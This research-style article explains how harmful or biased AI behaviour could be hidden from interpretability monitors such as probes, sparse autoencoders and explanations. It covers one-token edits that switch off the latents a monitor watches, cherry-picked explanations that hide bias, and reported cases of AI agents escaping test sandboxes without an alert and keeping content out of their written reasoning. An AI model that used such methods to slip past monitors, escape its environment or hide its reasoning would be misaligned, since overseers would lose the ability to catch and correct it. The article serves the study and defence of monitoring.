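# Concealment of harmful or biased AI behaviour from interpretability-based monitors

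## What interpretability monitors read and report

An AI monitor is a system that watches another AI system at work and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Most monitors in use today watch from the outside. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the usual arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026): one advanced AI agent reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes to plan them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. An interpretability-based monitor judges a model by its internal computations, or by an explanation that a separate method computes from the model.

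The people who depend on such a monitor can seldom check it. Downstream users, such as a hospital that licenses a model, an auditor with limited access or an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan, see only the model's output and the monitor's report. They lack white-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as the unrestricted ability to observe a system's internal workings. If the monitor fails to report harmful or biased behaviour, these users may have no other way of finding out about it.

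### From activations to readings

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, the model computes a list of numbers called an activation, written here as *h*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for lay readers, describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. In a large model, *h* has thousands of entries, and a person learns almost nothing by looking at them. Every monitor of activations therefore needs a method that turns *h* into something usable, which is called the monitor's reading.

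A **probe** turns an activation into a single score. Researchers collect inputs with known labels, say a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, record the model's activation on each, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each entry of *h* by a learned weight, add up the results along with a constant, and squeeze the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

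*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

A score of 0.93 for "harmful request" means the activation is well on the harmful side of the boundary the probe learned in training. Calculating the score takes little enough compute to run on live traffic. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect, in real time, when a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a stake in the result. A probe is limited by the labelled examples used to train it. A probe trained on requests about weapons may give requests about fraud a low score, and if the harmful examples were longer than the harmless ones, the probe may partly be measuring length.

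A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) gives a fuller reading. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

*z* = φ(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of learned weights with one row for each entry of *z*, and *b* is a list of constants. The function φ removes weak responses, for example by setting every negative number to zero or by keeping only the few largest. Each entry of *z* is called a latent. During training, a second network reconstructs *h* from *z* and is rewarded, together with the first, for close reconstructions that use few active latents. The hope is that each latent then stands for one concept. After training, a person or another model labels each latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active and describing what they seem to have in common. The statement "the password latent is active" therefore depends on both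 a calculation and someone's interpretation of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that latents are sometimes difficult to interpret and that SAEs can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. A concept that the model uses may have no latent.

Two methods can also give different readings of the same activation. The Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. It does this by averaging how changes in an activation affect what comes later, over many positions in many texts. Some positions add mostly noise to that average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably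 identified the intermediate concepts that a model used in its reasoning. The older version could therefore miss a concept that the model represents.

A **text reader** turns an activation into words. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer takes the activation *h* and writes a short description *t*. A reconstructor gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two,

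*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*t*)‖²

where AR is the reconstructor. If the text holds enough information to rebuild *h*, it must carry much of what *h* carried. The researchers measure this as the fraction of variance explained, on which 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy. Their trained readers reach 0.6 to 0.8.

That formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the team first trains both parts on summaries of ordinary text, then penalises drift from that starting point. Ensuring that the description is true is harder. For a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Such invented details usually fit the passage's theme, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often correct, so the researchers look for themes and repetitions. Used this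 way, the method has helped explain puzzling model behaviour. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the team to faulty training data in which prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in other languages.

Text readers also report things that a model never states in its output, such as signs that it represents the present situation as a test. The researchers had no known answer to compare these reports against, so they checked them indirectly. They found the signs more often in transcripts of evaluations than in transcripts of real use, and less often after they made the test inputs more realistic. These results support trusting the signs when they appear, but give much less reason to trust their absence from a description.

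Activation oracles, a related kind of text reader, answer questions about an activation. Researchers train them on cases where the source text already supplies the answer, which limits what they can learn.

A **post-hoc explanation** is an account of a model's decision that a separate method computes afterwards, often as a score for each input feature. The method need not use activations. LIME, for example, varies the input many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output among the features. If a model gives a loan applicant a 10% chance of approval and the average applicant 50%, SHAP might assign −20 percentage points to late payments, −15 to income and −5 to postcode. An auditor looking for discrimination reads these scores, and the applicant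 may too. The scores describe the decision only as accurately as the simpler calculation matches the model's behaviour.

### Reading, rule and recipient

A monitor needs a reading, a rule that turns the reading into an alert, and a recipient for the alert. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions that detection can trigger automated safeguards and human review, so the recipient may be a program or a person.

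SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a method that separates reading a model's activations from applying rules to what is found. GAVEL looks in the activations for small elements such as "create content" or "personal information", then uses logical statements to combine them and detect a particular threat, for instance phishing (fake messages that get people to hand over secrets). The researchers want an open library of elements and rules, like the shared rule sets that security teams already use against malicious software. Because the elements and rules are separate, a team can add a rule for a new kind of fraud without training a new probe, provided that GAVEL already detects the elements the rule needs.

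An example with invented numbers shows the parts at work. A bank runs an assistant for its staff, and someone asks it for an email that looks like an official notice and requests the reader's password. The activation has four entries here, to keep the sums short:

*h* = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2, 0.1)

The bank's SAE has three latents, labelled "impersonating an organisation", "asking for a password" and "cooking". The impersonation latent has weights (1.0, −1.0, 1.5, 0.0) and constant −0.7. Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 0.8 + 0.5 + 1.8 + 0.0 − 0.7 = 2.4. The password latent has weights (0.5, 0.0, 1.5, 1.0) and constant −0.4, which gives 1.9. The sum for cooking is negative, so φ sets it to zero. The reading is *z* = (2.4, 1.9, 0).

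The bank's rule raises an alert when the values for "impersonation" and "password" are both above 1.0. Both are in this case, so a security analyst at the bank receives the conversation with the two labels and stops the email before it goes out.

Now suppose the request is worded slightly differently, and the third entry of the activation falls from 1.2 to 0.4. The impersonation reading drops to 1.2 and the password reading to 0.7. The model writes the same email as before, but the monitor sends no alert because the password reading is below the threshold.

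A monitor can also miss harmful behaviour because no rule covers it. Another user asks for a forged invoice from one of the bank's suppliers, with a new account number for the payment. The readings are accurate. Impersonation is at 2.2, and password is at 0 because the request has nothing to do with passwords. But the monitor raises no alert, because nobody wrote a rule for invoices. The bank could broaden the rule to raise an alert on impersonation alone, but then every employee who drafts a letter in a department's name might trigger it, and the analyst would soon stop reading the alerts.

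Finally, harmful behaviour can stay hidden because of who receives the alert. The reading and the rule can both work, but the alert can go to a dashboard at the company that sold the assistant, whose contract does not oblige it to tell the bank. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators test for this kind of problem inside AI companies. They want evidence that monitors cover every internal use of a model, would detect an agent acting outside human control, and can be trusted. They also ask whether a company would appropriately disclose an incident that its monitor caught.

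A monitor that is switched off looks the same to the person receiving its reports as one that has found nothing. In July 2026, AI agents working through a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report on the breach, in which the company said its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. That monitor reads text, but a monitor of activations can be left off just as easily.

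### Misses, instability and concealment

When a small change to the input makes an alert disappear, evaluators need to check what the model did before concluding that the monitor failed. The reworded request at the bank might have led the model to refuse. A monitor for harmful *conduct* should then raise no alert, but a monitor for harmful *requests* should still raise one, because the request is just as harmful as before. The worrying case is when the output stays the same and only the report changes. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases if they record only the monitor's report.

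The miss rate is the share of harmful or biased cases on which the monitor gives no alert. If the bank's assistant receives 200 harmful requests in a month and 30 pass without an alert, the miss rate is 15%. The rate does not show why the monitor missed those requests, which matters for predicting next month's rate.

Some of the 30 will be ordinary misses. The forged invoice is one, because a gap in the rule would have let it pass in any wording. Others come from instability, where ordinary variation in the input changes the reading without anyone intending it. For example, the password latent might fall below its threshold because an employee typed "mail" instead of "email". Concealment is a miss that someone causes on purpose while the behaviour continues. The numbers in the log may be identical to those of an accidental miss, so only evidence about how the input or the model came to be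 as it is can show intent.

Instability in a monitor's readings is relevant to concealment but does not prove it. If accidental rewordings often move a reading across its threshold, someone who wants to avoid being flagged needs little effort. A reading that holds steady under a hundred ordinary rewordings is weaker evidence that concealment is hard, because those rewordings are more or less random, while someone trying to evade the monitor would search for a wording that works. A stability test therefore mainly gives information about accidental changes, and it gives information about deliberate concealment only to the extent that the test included a search for the worst case.

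### Why developers want to read internals now

Until recently, developers had a convenient alternative in the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they act, which a monitor can read like any other text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from several AI companies and research groups, recommended investing in such monitors alongside existing safety methods. It also warned that they miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

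*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on AISI's tests of models before release and reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives figures from those tests. Without writing down any working, earlier models could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, so a model can now do work of that difficulty without leaving any written reasoning for a monitor to read. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models withhold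 content this way in ordinary use.

Monitors that check only actions can also miss harmful behaviour. In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alert, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% should be read with caution because it excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of all runs, and because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

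Developers expect models to keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two stand-ins for this difficulty: how well a model reasons without writing, and how far it can control its written reasoning. Unwritten reasoning improved in base models that predict text better and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that monitoring will get harder as models grow more capable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that outputs and written reasoning may reveal less because more of the work happens without words, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations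 directly. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a complete understanding of how networks work. It now favours research that could help safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months.

The argument for reading models' internals still rests partly on a prediction about future systems. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, and OpenAI says that a monitor of written reasoning would have been enough in July. AISI also lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that future systems may lose, so monitoring activations is not guaranteed to keep working. It adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of these properties.

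For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Jordan Taylor and four colleagues at AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. They call methods that examine a model's internals "a promising backstop" but judge them not yet mature enough to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere. Simple linear probes are beginning to appear in some commercial products. More advanced techniques help auditors experimentally, but Taylor and his colleagues do not consider them ready for broad use where safety depends on them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which works on such methods, reached a similar view. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. In a passage that Henry quotes, the team concedes that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long stretches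 in complex environments. Developers want a new kind of monitor most for these models.

People will have to rely on these monitors while the methods are still young. Most of them will never see an activation, so they need to know what they can conclude when a monitor raises no alarm. That depends on how often the monitor misses harmful requests. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is harmful, and that the monitor misses 15% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. If it raises no alarm, the chance that the request was harmful falls from 1% to about 0.15%, which is a useful reduction. If someone has found a way to push the miss rate up to 90%, the chance falls only to about 0.92%, so the lack of an alarm provides almost no information. People who see only that there was no alarm can't tell which miss rate applies.

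## Who could want a silent monitor, and what they can change

The miss rate that applies depends partly on whether anyone is trying to stop the monitor from raising an alarm. Security engineers address this with a threat model, a short written statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can see and what they can change. For a monitor, the statement should also identify who the attacker wants to mislead, because a trick that fools a loan applicant who sees a one-line explanation may not fool a safety team that can read the full log.

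### When provider and recipient want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two situations in which someone explains a model's decision. In a cooperative context, the provider and the recipient of the explanation want the same thing. For example, a company that builds a tool for diagnosing skin cancer works closely with the doctors who use it and gains nothing by misleading them. In an adversarial context, their interests conflict. The standard example is a bank that refuses a loan to a customer who suspects discrimination and wants grounds to contest the decision. The bank provides the explanation and knows that the customer may use it against the bank, so it has a reason to give one that nobody can contest.

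This conflict would matter less if each decision had one correct explanation, because an examiner could compare the bank's version with it. Bordt and colleagues argue that no such explanation exists. They first show that many explanations can fit the same decision. Using the same model and dataset, they applied four methods to explain one person's predicted income. SHAP gave a large weight to the person's age, while another method, DiCE, gave the largest weight to capital gains. Counterfactual explanations state what would have to be different for the decision to change ("with €10,000 more income, you would have received the loan"). In a German credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 of these for each person.

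The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. SHAP explanations also depend on the reference group with which each person is compared. In a toy example, switching from one subgroup to the whole population moved almost all the weight from one feature to another.

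Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no way to determine which explanation in this collection is right. A complicated model generally has no single internal reason for a decision that an expert could find and check explanations against. Researchers can rule out bad explanations, such as those that stay the same when the model changes, but they can't say which of the remaining ones is more correct. A provider with an interest in the outcome can therefore pick the explanation that suits it without lying.

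Other work supports the first step. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work, and found that they used no principled method to resolve them. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran ten counterfactual methods on one rejected credit applicant. One method suggested changing only the applicant's bank account status, and another only their other investments. A third changed all 14 features, including sex, and a fourth found no answer. A bank that wanted to keep sex out of the explanation could choose one of the first two methods. Disagreement between methods can also help in a cooperative setting, and *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) mentions using it to measure how uncertain an explanation is.

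The last step of the argument is the most open to challenge. A provider can choose the method only if nobody else has fixed it, and a regulator could fix it in advance. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied how much a stated procedure helps. In their example, Bob rejects Alice's loan application and claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible. Alice would have got the loan if she were male, with nothing else changed. Bob instead tells her to earn €10,000 more and work two more years, which breaks his rule because it changes two features rather than one.

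They then tested a similar case on a public income dataset, with a provider who secretly avoided any explanation that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to prefer the explanation closest to the original person, an auditor with the full code could detect a problem within ten cases. When the provider claimed to prefer the fewest changes, many explanations tied, so the first ten cases looked fine, but 8 of the first 100 revealed the deception. A precise rule therefore makes selection easier to catch. But a provider can look at the results before announcing a rule that fits them, and an auditor who reproduces every reported explanation still doesn't know which alternatives the provider tried and dropped. The underdetermination argument is strong when the provider writes the rule, but weaker when someone else writes it before seeing any results.

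### Does the argument reach readings of activations?

A probe or a sparse autoencoder always gives the same reading for the same activation, so a company can't make the "password" latent inactive by rerunning the calculation.

There is also ground truth for testing probes. An alert marks a request as harmful, so people can label a few thousand requests and measure how often the probe misses harmful ones. Some labels will be open to dispute, but that is a much smaller problem than having no ground truth. Underdetermination mainly affects claims about *why* a model did something, which a simple alert doesn't explain.

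SAEs give the provider more to change, because someone has to train the SAE before the fixed procedure can run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. In one case, with 131,000 latents per SAE, only 30% were shared across runs. The provider could in principle train several SAEs and keep one that has no clear latent for an awkward concept.

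*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this freedom is limited. The team trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model, and found that a latent from one had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. The latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. Those that did not were more often tied to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. The two studies used different models and SAE sizes, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a broad concept that matters to the model's predictions is probably harder to lose by retraining than a narrow one. Methods such as those in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are meant to make separate training runs arrive at the same latents, which would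 narrow the choice further. The company would still choose the layer, the labels and the alert threshold.

The full argument applies again when people use a model's internals to explain a decision. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of how a network computes a simple logical function. Many parts of the network each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that several competing explanations can fit all the evidence even after extensive experiments. A vendor who says that a hiring model "relies on the experience circuit" may be choosing one of several explanations that fit, much as the bank does.

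*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) borrows the terms "cooperative" and "adversarial" for SAE readings, and warns that adversaries could use small changes to the input to conceal harmful, deceptive or biased outputs from downstream users. Unlike the bank, a user who rewords a prompt can't choose among several valid readings of one activation and has to find a new activation whose reading happens to be harmless. Underdetermination gives no reason to expect that to be easy, so evidence for this threat has to come from measuring how far small input changes move the readings.

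### Three parties and what they can alter

| Party | Possible motive | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who writes the input | Get harmful help | The model's replies, and any block | The wording of requests |
| Third party whose text reaches the model | Turn the model against its user | Often nothing | A web page, email or document |
| Company that supplies model and explanation | Avoid liability, promote its beliefs, earn more | Everything | The model, the monitor and the report |

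Developers of activation monitors have mostly had the first party in mind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that check users' prompts to Google's Gemini for requests to help with cyberattacks. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for the same purpose at Reflection AI. In both cases, the company that runs the monitor also acts on its alerts, and the adversary is a customer.

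*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) gives an unusually complete threat model for this customer. The attacker wants output that breaks the provider's policy. They know the base model and the monitoring method, can send unlimited requests and have unlimited computing power, but they don't know a secret key that the monitor uses and can't query the monitor directly. The last assumption is hard to maintain if the service blocks a conversation whenever the monitor raises an alert, because the user can learn something about the monitor's reading from each block. A provider that sends alerts to a reviewer without interrupting the conversation reveals less, but the user may receive the harmful answer before anyone reviews it.

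A third party can get text to a model that browses the web, opens email or reads documents. Alfano and colleagues included this route in their tests, using an automated attacker that could replace the results of an agent's tools before the agent saw them. An outsider who plants text on a web page usually has far less control, and can't see the reply or easily try again. In this case the user is a victim and would want the monitor to raise an alert.

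The company has the most access. Goethals and colleagues list its possible motives: hiding an unfair model (fairwashing), shifting the blame for an accident, promoting its own beliefs (for instance by giving applicants it dislikes advice they can't follow), or steering people towards whatever earns it the most. Huang and Hooker, in a 2026 article for the Wharton School, describe research in which they altered an insurance pricing model so that a standard plot of its behaviour looked neutral on drivers' age, while its predictions for real policyholders hardly changed. Such a plot could reassure executives, boards and regulators.

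A company can also choose a model that already makes the decisions it wants. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) searched thousands of ordinary models trained on the same data for ones that scored almost as well as the best model from a smaller, good-faith search but decided particular cases differently. When they allowed an error at most 1% worse than that model's, they could reverse the decision for 12.8% of the people in one credit dataset and 48.5% in another. Further performance checks reduced these figures to 9.3% and 35.0%.

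Chou and colleagues explain why this is hard for an audit to catch. An auditor who receives only documents, or can only query the model, would miss both a model with edited parameters and one picked from many candidates. Access to the training data and code exposes the edits, but the picked model still passes because the code did produce it. To catch the picked model, the auditor needs a search plan to which the company committed beforehand. Chou and colleagues worked with prediction models on tabular data and with wildfire estimates. A probe is also a classifier, so a company could plausibly choose, from several equally accurate probes, one that misses an inconvenient type of case, though nobody has shown this experimentally.

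Barez and colleagues also list, as an open challenge, the possibility that a model learns to hide suspicious internal activity when developers monitor it.

### Four conditions for concealment

For any of these parties to conceal harmful or biased behaviour, four things must be true at once:

1. The behaviour persists after the change.
2. The reading changes enough that no alert goes out.
3. The change looks unremarkable to whoever might see it.
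4. The recipient has no other evidence of the behaviour.

The chance that one attempt succeeds is the chance that the first condition holds, times the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on. If each of the four conditions has an even chance once the earlier ones hold, an attempt succeeds 1 time in 16. But someone who can make 20 independent attempts at those odds has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

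The list also helps in interpreting experiments. Li and colleagues tested the second condition directly by checking whether the models still represented the original topic. In most cases, separate probes trained on the same activations could still detect it. This is encouraging for defenders, who could use such a probe as additional evidence. But the researchers followed each input with a short prompt asking what the sentence was about. They did not measure whether a model would still carry out a harmful request after the edit, so the first condition remains open.

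**A harmful answer in a chat service.** The threat model might be a user with an ordinary account who wants working instructions for breaking into a company's network, can change only the wording of the conversation, and wants to keep the provider from noticing. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Reflection AI's model Beam and estimated that 8.27% got harmful help from the model. The figure fell to 0.56% when they counted every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the reply as blocked. So about 1 attack in 12 got harmful help, and the probe failed to flag about 1 in 15 of those.

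The first condition looks like the hardest to meet in a single attempt. The attackers were trying to get harmful answers and failed 11 times out of 12. They were not trying to evade the probe, because the researchers added it in the replay, so 1 in 15 probably understates how often a determined attacker would get past it. Such an attacker also needs a single wording that both evades the probe and gets the model to answer.

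The third condition rules out strings of odd characters that a reviewer would notice. The fourth is difficult to meet because the provider holds the full text of the conversation and can have a second model read it, though that model can miss harmful passages too. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations, the text monitor that Alfano and colleagues tested caught 72.7% of harmful passages and their probe caught 93.1%. If their misses were independent, only about 2% of harmful passages would escape both. But the two monitors may well miss the same passages, in which case as many as 6.9% could escape both.

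Retrying improves an attacker's chance of meeting the first condition. In a separate test on Beam, the automated attacker achieved 84 of 100 harmful goals when it could make up to 256 queries for each. On a live service, that many attempts would leave a long trail in the logs, which makes the fourth condition harder to meet.

**A biased hiring screen.** In one possible threat model, a vendor sells a model that scores women's CVs lower than men's and wants employers and auditors to believe otherwise. The vendor controls the model, the explanation and the instructions that surround each CV. Applicants write most of the input, but they have no reason to hide the bias. If a small change to the input concealed it, the vendor probably made that change, perhaps by rewording an instruction that the system adds to every application.

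The vendor gives up almost nothing to meet the first condition, because it can leave the decisions alone and change only the explanation. The second is easier for the vendor than for the chat user, because the vendor can see every reading first. The third is also easy. *X Hacking* (2024) describes searching through combinations of individually defensible modelling choices for a model with the desired explanation. Quality scores don't reliably expose this selection. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, and in 25 of them the run forbidden to mention sensitive features gave shorter explanations on average, even though the other run had more options to choose from.

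That leaves the fourth condition as the hardest to meet. A rejected applicant sees one decision and one explanation, and usually has no other evidence. But an employer with a year of decisions can count how many men and women the model passed, without consulting the explanations. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners who can query the model to test its decisions directly. One conversation can reveal the harm in the chat service, whereas the hiring screen's bias shows only across many decisions, because any single rejection may look reasonable. The vendor's success therefore depends on who gets to see the decisions together.

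### How remote is the threat?

Few people are likely to bother silencing a monitor. Li and colleagues searched for their edits using calculations inside the model, which a customer of a closed service can't perform. The edits were also less effective on a different model. Most attackers have easier options. Someone refused by one chat service can try another with weaker safeguards. A company with no duty to disclose anything could simply lie, as Chou and colleagues point out. It could also switch the monitor off or write rules with convenient gaps.

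The access argument is weaker for openly released models. *Activation Watermarking* notes that providers commonly build services on such models, including Qwen and Kimi. An attacker can download the same base model and practise attacks on it in private, although the provider's version may differ after further training. The tools for reading activations can also be public. Li and colleagues used openly available models and SAEs on a single graphics processor.

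An attacker with a private copy of a model may not need to fool anyone's monitor, because the copy will answer harmful questions with no monitor running. The exception is an attacker who needs a particular deployment, such as someone who wants a bank's own assistant to send a payment, which a private copy cannot do. Open weights therefore matter most for attacks on systems that hold money, data or permissions, including attacks by third parties who could not otherwise inspect the model.

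The company that supplies the model doesn't face the access problem. A duty to disclose also makes selection more attractive relative to lying, because a false statement can bring severe penalties and a vague phrase such as "model search" probably won't. The evidence comes from researchers playing the company's role, mostly on public datasets, so it shows how easy selection would be but gives little indication of how often companies do it. An employer that buys both the screening model and its explanations from one vendor should still include that vendor in its threat model.

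## Measuring how far a small input change moves the reading

How easily a reworded request could evade a monitor depends partly on how far a small change in the text moves the reading. Li and colleagues devised a procedure for measuring this on sparse autoencoders and found that changing one token could replace most of the active latents. The effect on a monitor would depend on which latents it tracks and how its rule uses them.

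### Measuring the edit and the reading

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. If every word is one token, "send me the report" is at distance 1 from "send me the full report" and distance 2 from "send him the full report". Li and colleagues kept the distance at 1 by either replacing one token in each text or adding one at the end.

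To compare two readings, they take the *k* most active latents on each text and count how many appear in both sets. If I(*z*) is the set for the original and I(*z*′) is the set for the altered text, then

concept overlap = |I(*z*) ∩ I(*z*′)| / *k*

An overlap of 1 means both texts have the same top *k* latents, and 0 means they have none in common. The formula does not include how strongly each latent responds.

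Concept overlap describes the whole pattern, but a monitor's rule usually involves only a few latents. The researchers therefore also tested latents one at a time, recording only whether an edit switched a chosen latent on or off. The two measures can give different results, because an edit might replace half the pattern but leave the "password" latent active, or switch off that latent and change almost nothing else.

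An ideal reading would change when the meaning of the text changes and stay the same when it doesn't. If the reading changes when the meaning hasn't, a harmful request might no longer activate the latents that would have triggered an alert. If the reading stays the same when the meaning has changed, a harmful request can produce the same reading as a question about gardening. This also makes the latents' labels less informative, because unrelated texts activate the same latents.

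Li and colleagues tested for both failures. In their untargeted tests, they looked for the edit that changed the reading most, in any direction. In their targeted tests, they looked for an edit that made the reading resemble that of a specific unrelated sentence.

They define robustness by the worst case. For a text *x*, the quantity of interest in the untargeted tests is the largest loss of overlap that any permitted edit can cause:

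max (1 − concept overlap), over all *x*′ within edit distance 1 of *x*

Trying every token in every position would take a long time, so the researchers used an automated search, which can find bad cases but can't prove that no worse ones exist. They expect that more computing power would have produced larger changes.

### An alert that rests on three latents

Suppose a harmful request activates 40 latents, and only 10 of them are still among the 40 most active after a one-token edit. The overlap is then 25%. If the monitor tracks three of the original 40 latents, whether it still raises an alert depends on its alert rule and on which 10 remain in the top 40.

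If the ten survivors were a random draw, they would include all three watched latents about 1% of the time, at least two 15% of the time, and at least one 59% of the time. A rule that requires all three would almost always lose the alert. Requiring only one would keep it more often than not, but would cause more false alarms.

The latents that stay in the top 40 are unlikely to be a random sample, though. A latent that responds strongly must weaken more before it leaves the top 40, so if the monitor watches the three strongest latents, all of them may remain. But if someone chose the edit to suppress those three, perhaps none will.

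Concept overlap can also stay high when an alert is lost. When someone reworded the bank's password request, both latents stayed active, so the overlap was 100%, but the alert disappeared because the password latent had fallen below its alert threshold.

Conversely, a latent can keep its full strength but drop out of the top 40 because other latents have overtaken it. In some SAEs, only a fixed number of latents can be active at once. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) points out that a new latent in these SAEs can switch on only if another switches off. Converting an overlap figure into a miss rate requires knowing the monitor's rule.

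### What one token did to the readings

In the first version of their study, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested two models on two sets of texts. Li and colleagues published the later version in March 2026 at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference. It covers three models: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. The researchers used existing SAEs with between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents.

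They drew the texts for the later version from four datasets. In each, they paired an original text with an unrelated one:

| Dataset | Original text | Unrelated text | Usual length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful instruction | Harmless prompt | 10 to 20 |
| AG News | Business headline | Sports headline | 5 to 10 |
| SST2 | Positive review sentence | Negative review sentence | 10 to 20 |
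| Art & Science | Sentence on art or the humanities | Sentence on science or technology | 20 to 30 |

For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, they selected 200 pairs in which the two texts shared less than 30% of their top latents (35% for the smallest model). They set *k* to the number of latents that the unrelated text activated. They took the reading at the last position of the input, after the closing prompt about the previous sentence.

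The results are averaged over separate searches, one for each token position, including positions where an edit achieved little. An attacker would use the best position, so the averages understate what the most effective edit can do.

In the untargeted tests, changing one token reduced the overlap between a text's reading and its original reading from 100% to roughly 20 to 30%. Unrelated pairs in the first version shared 31% of their top latents in one dataset and 33% in the other before any edits. The one-token change therefore left a text's reading about as different from its original as the readings of two unrelated sentences are from each other. Some of the remaining overlap probably comes from the closing prompt, which was the same for every text.

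In the targeted tests, a one-token change could nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text. Targeted edits are harder than untargeted ones because they have to activate particular new latents, not just suppress the old ones. Both kinds of edit also worked when the researchers took readings at other layers of the models. At deeper layers, the untargeted edits left less of the original pattern, but the targeted edits didn't bring the reading as close to that of the unrelated text.

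For single latents, Li and colleagues report that the search could switch over 60% of those selected, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. These figures match the targeted tests in the first version, whose results separate the settings clearly:

| Latents tested | Aim | Switched by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive on the original, active on the unrelated text (targeted) | On | 56–64% |
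| Active on the original, inactive on the unrelated text (targeted) | Off | 82–95% |
| Weakest on the original (untargeted) | On | 0% |
| Strongest on the original (untargeted) | Off | 23–34% |

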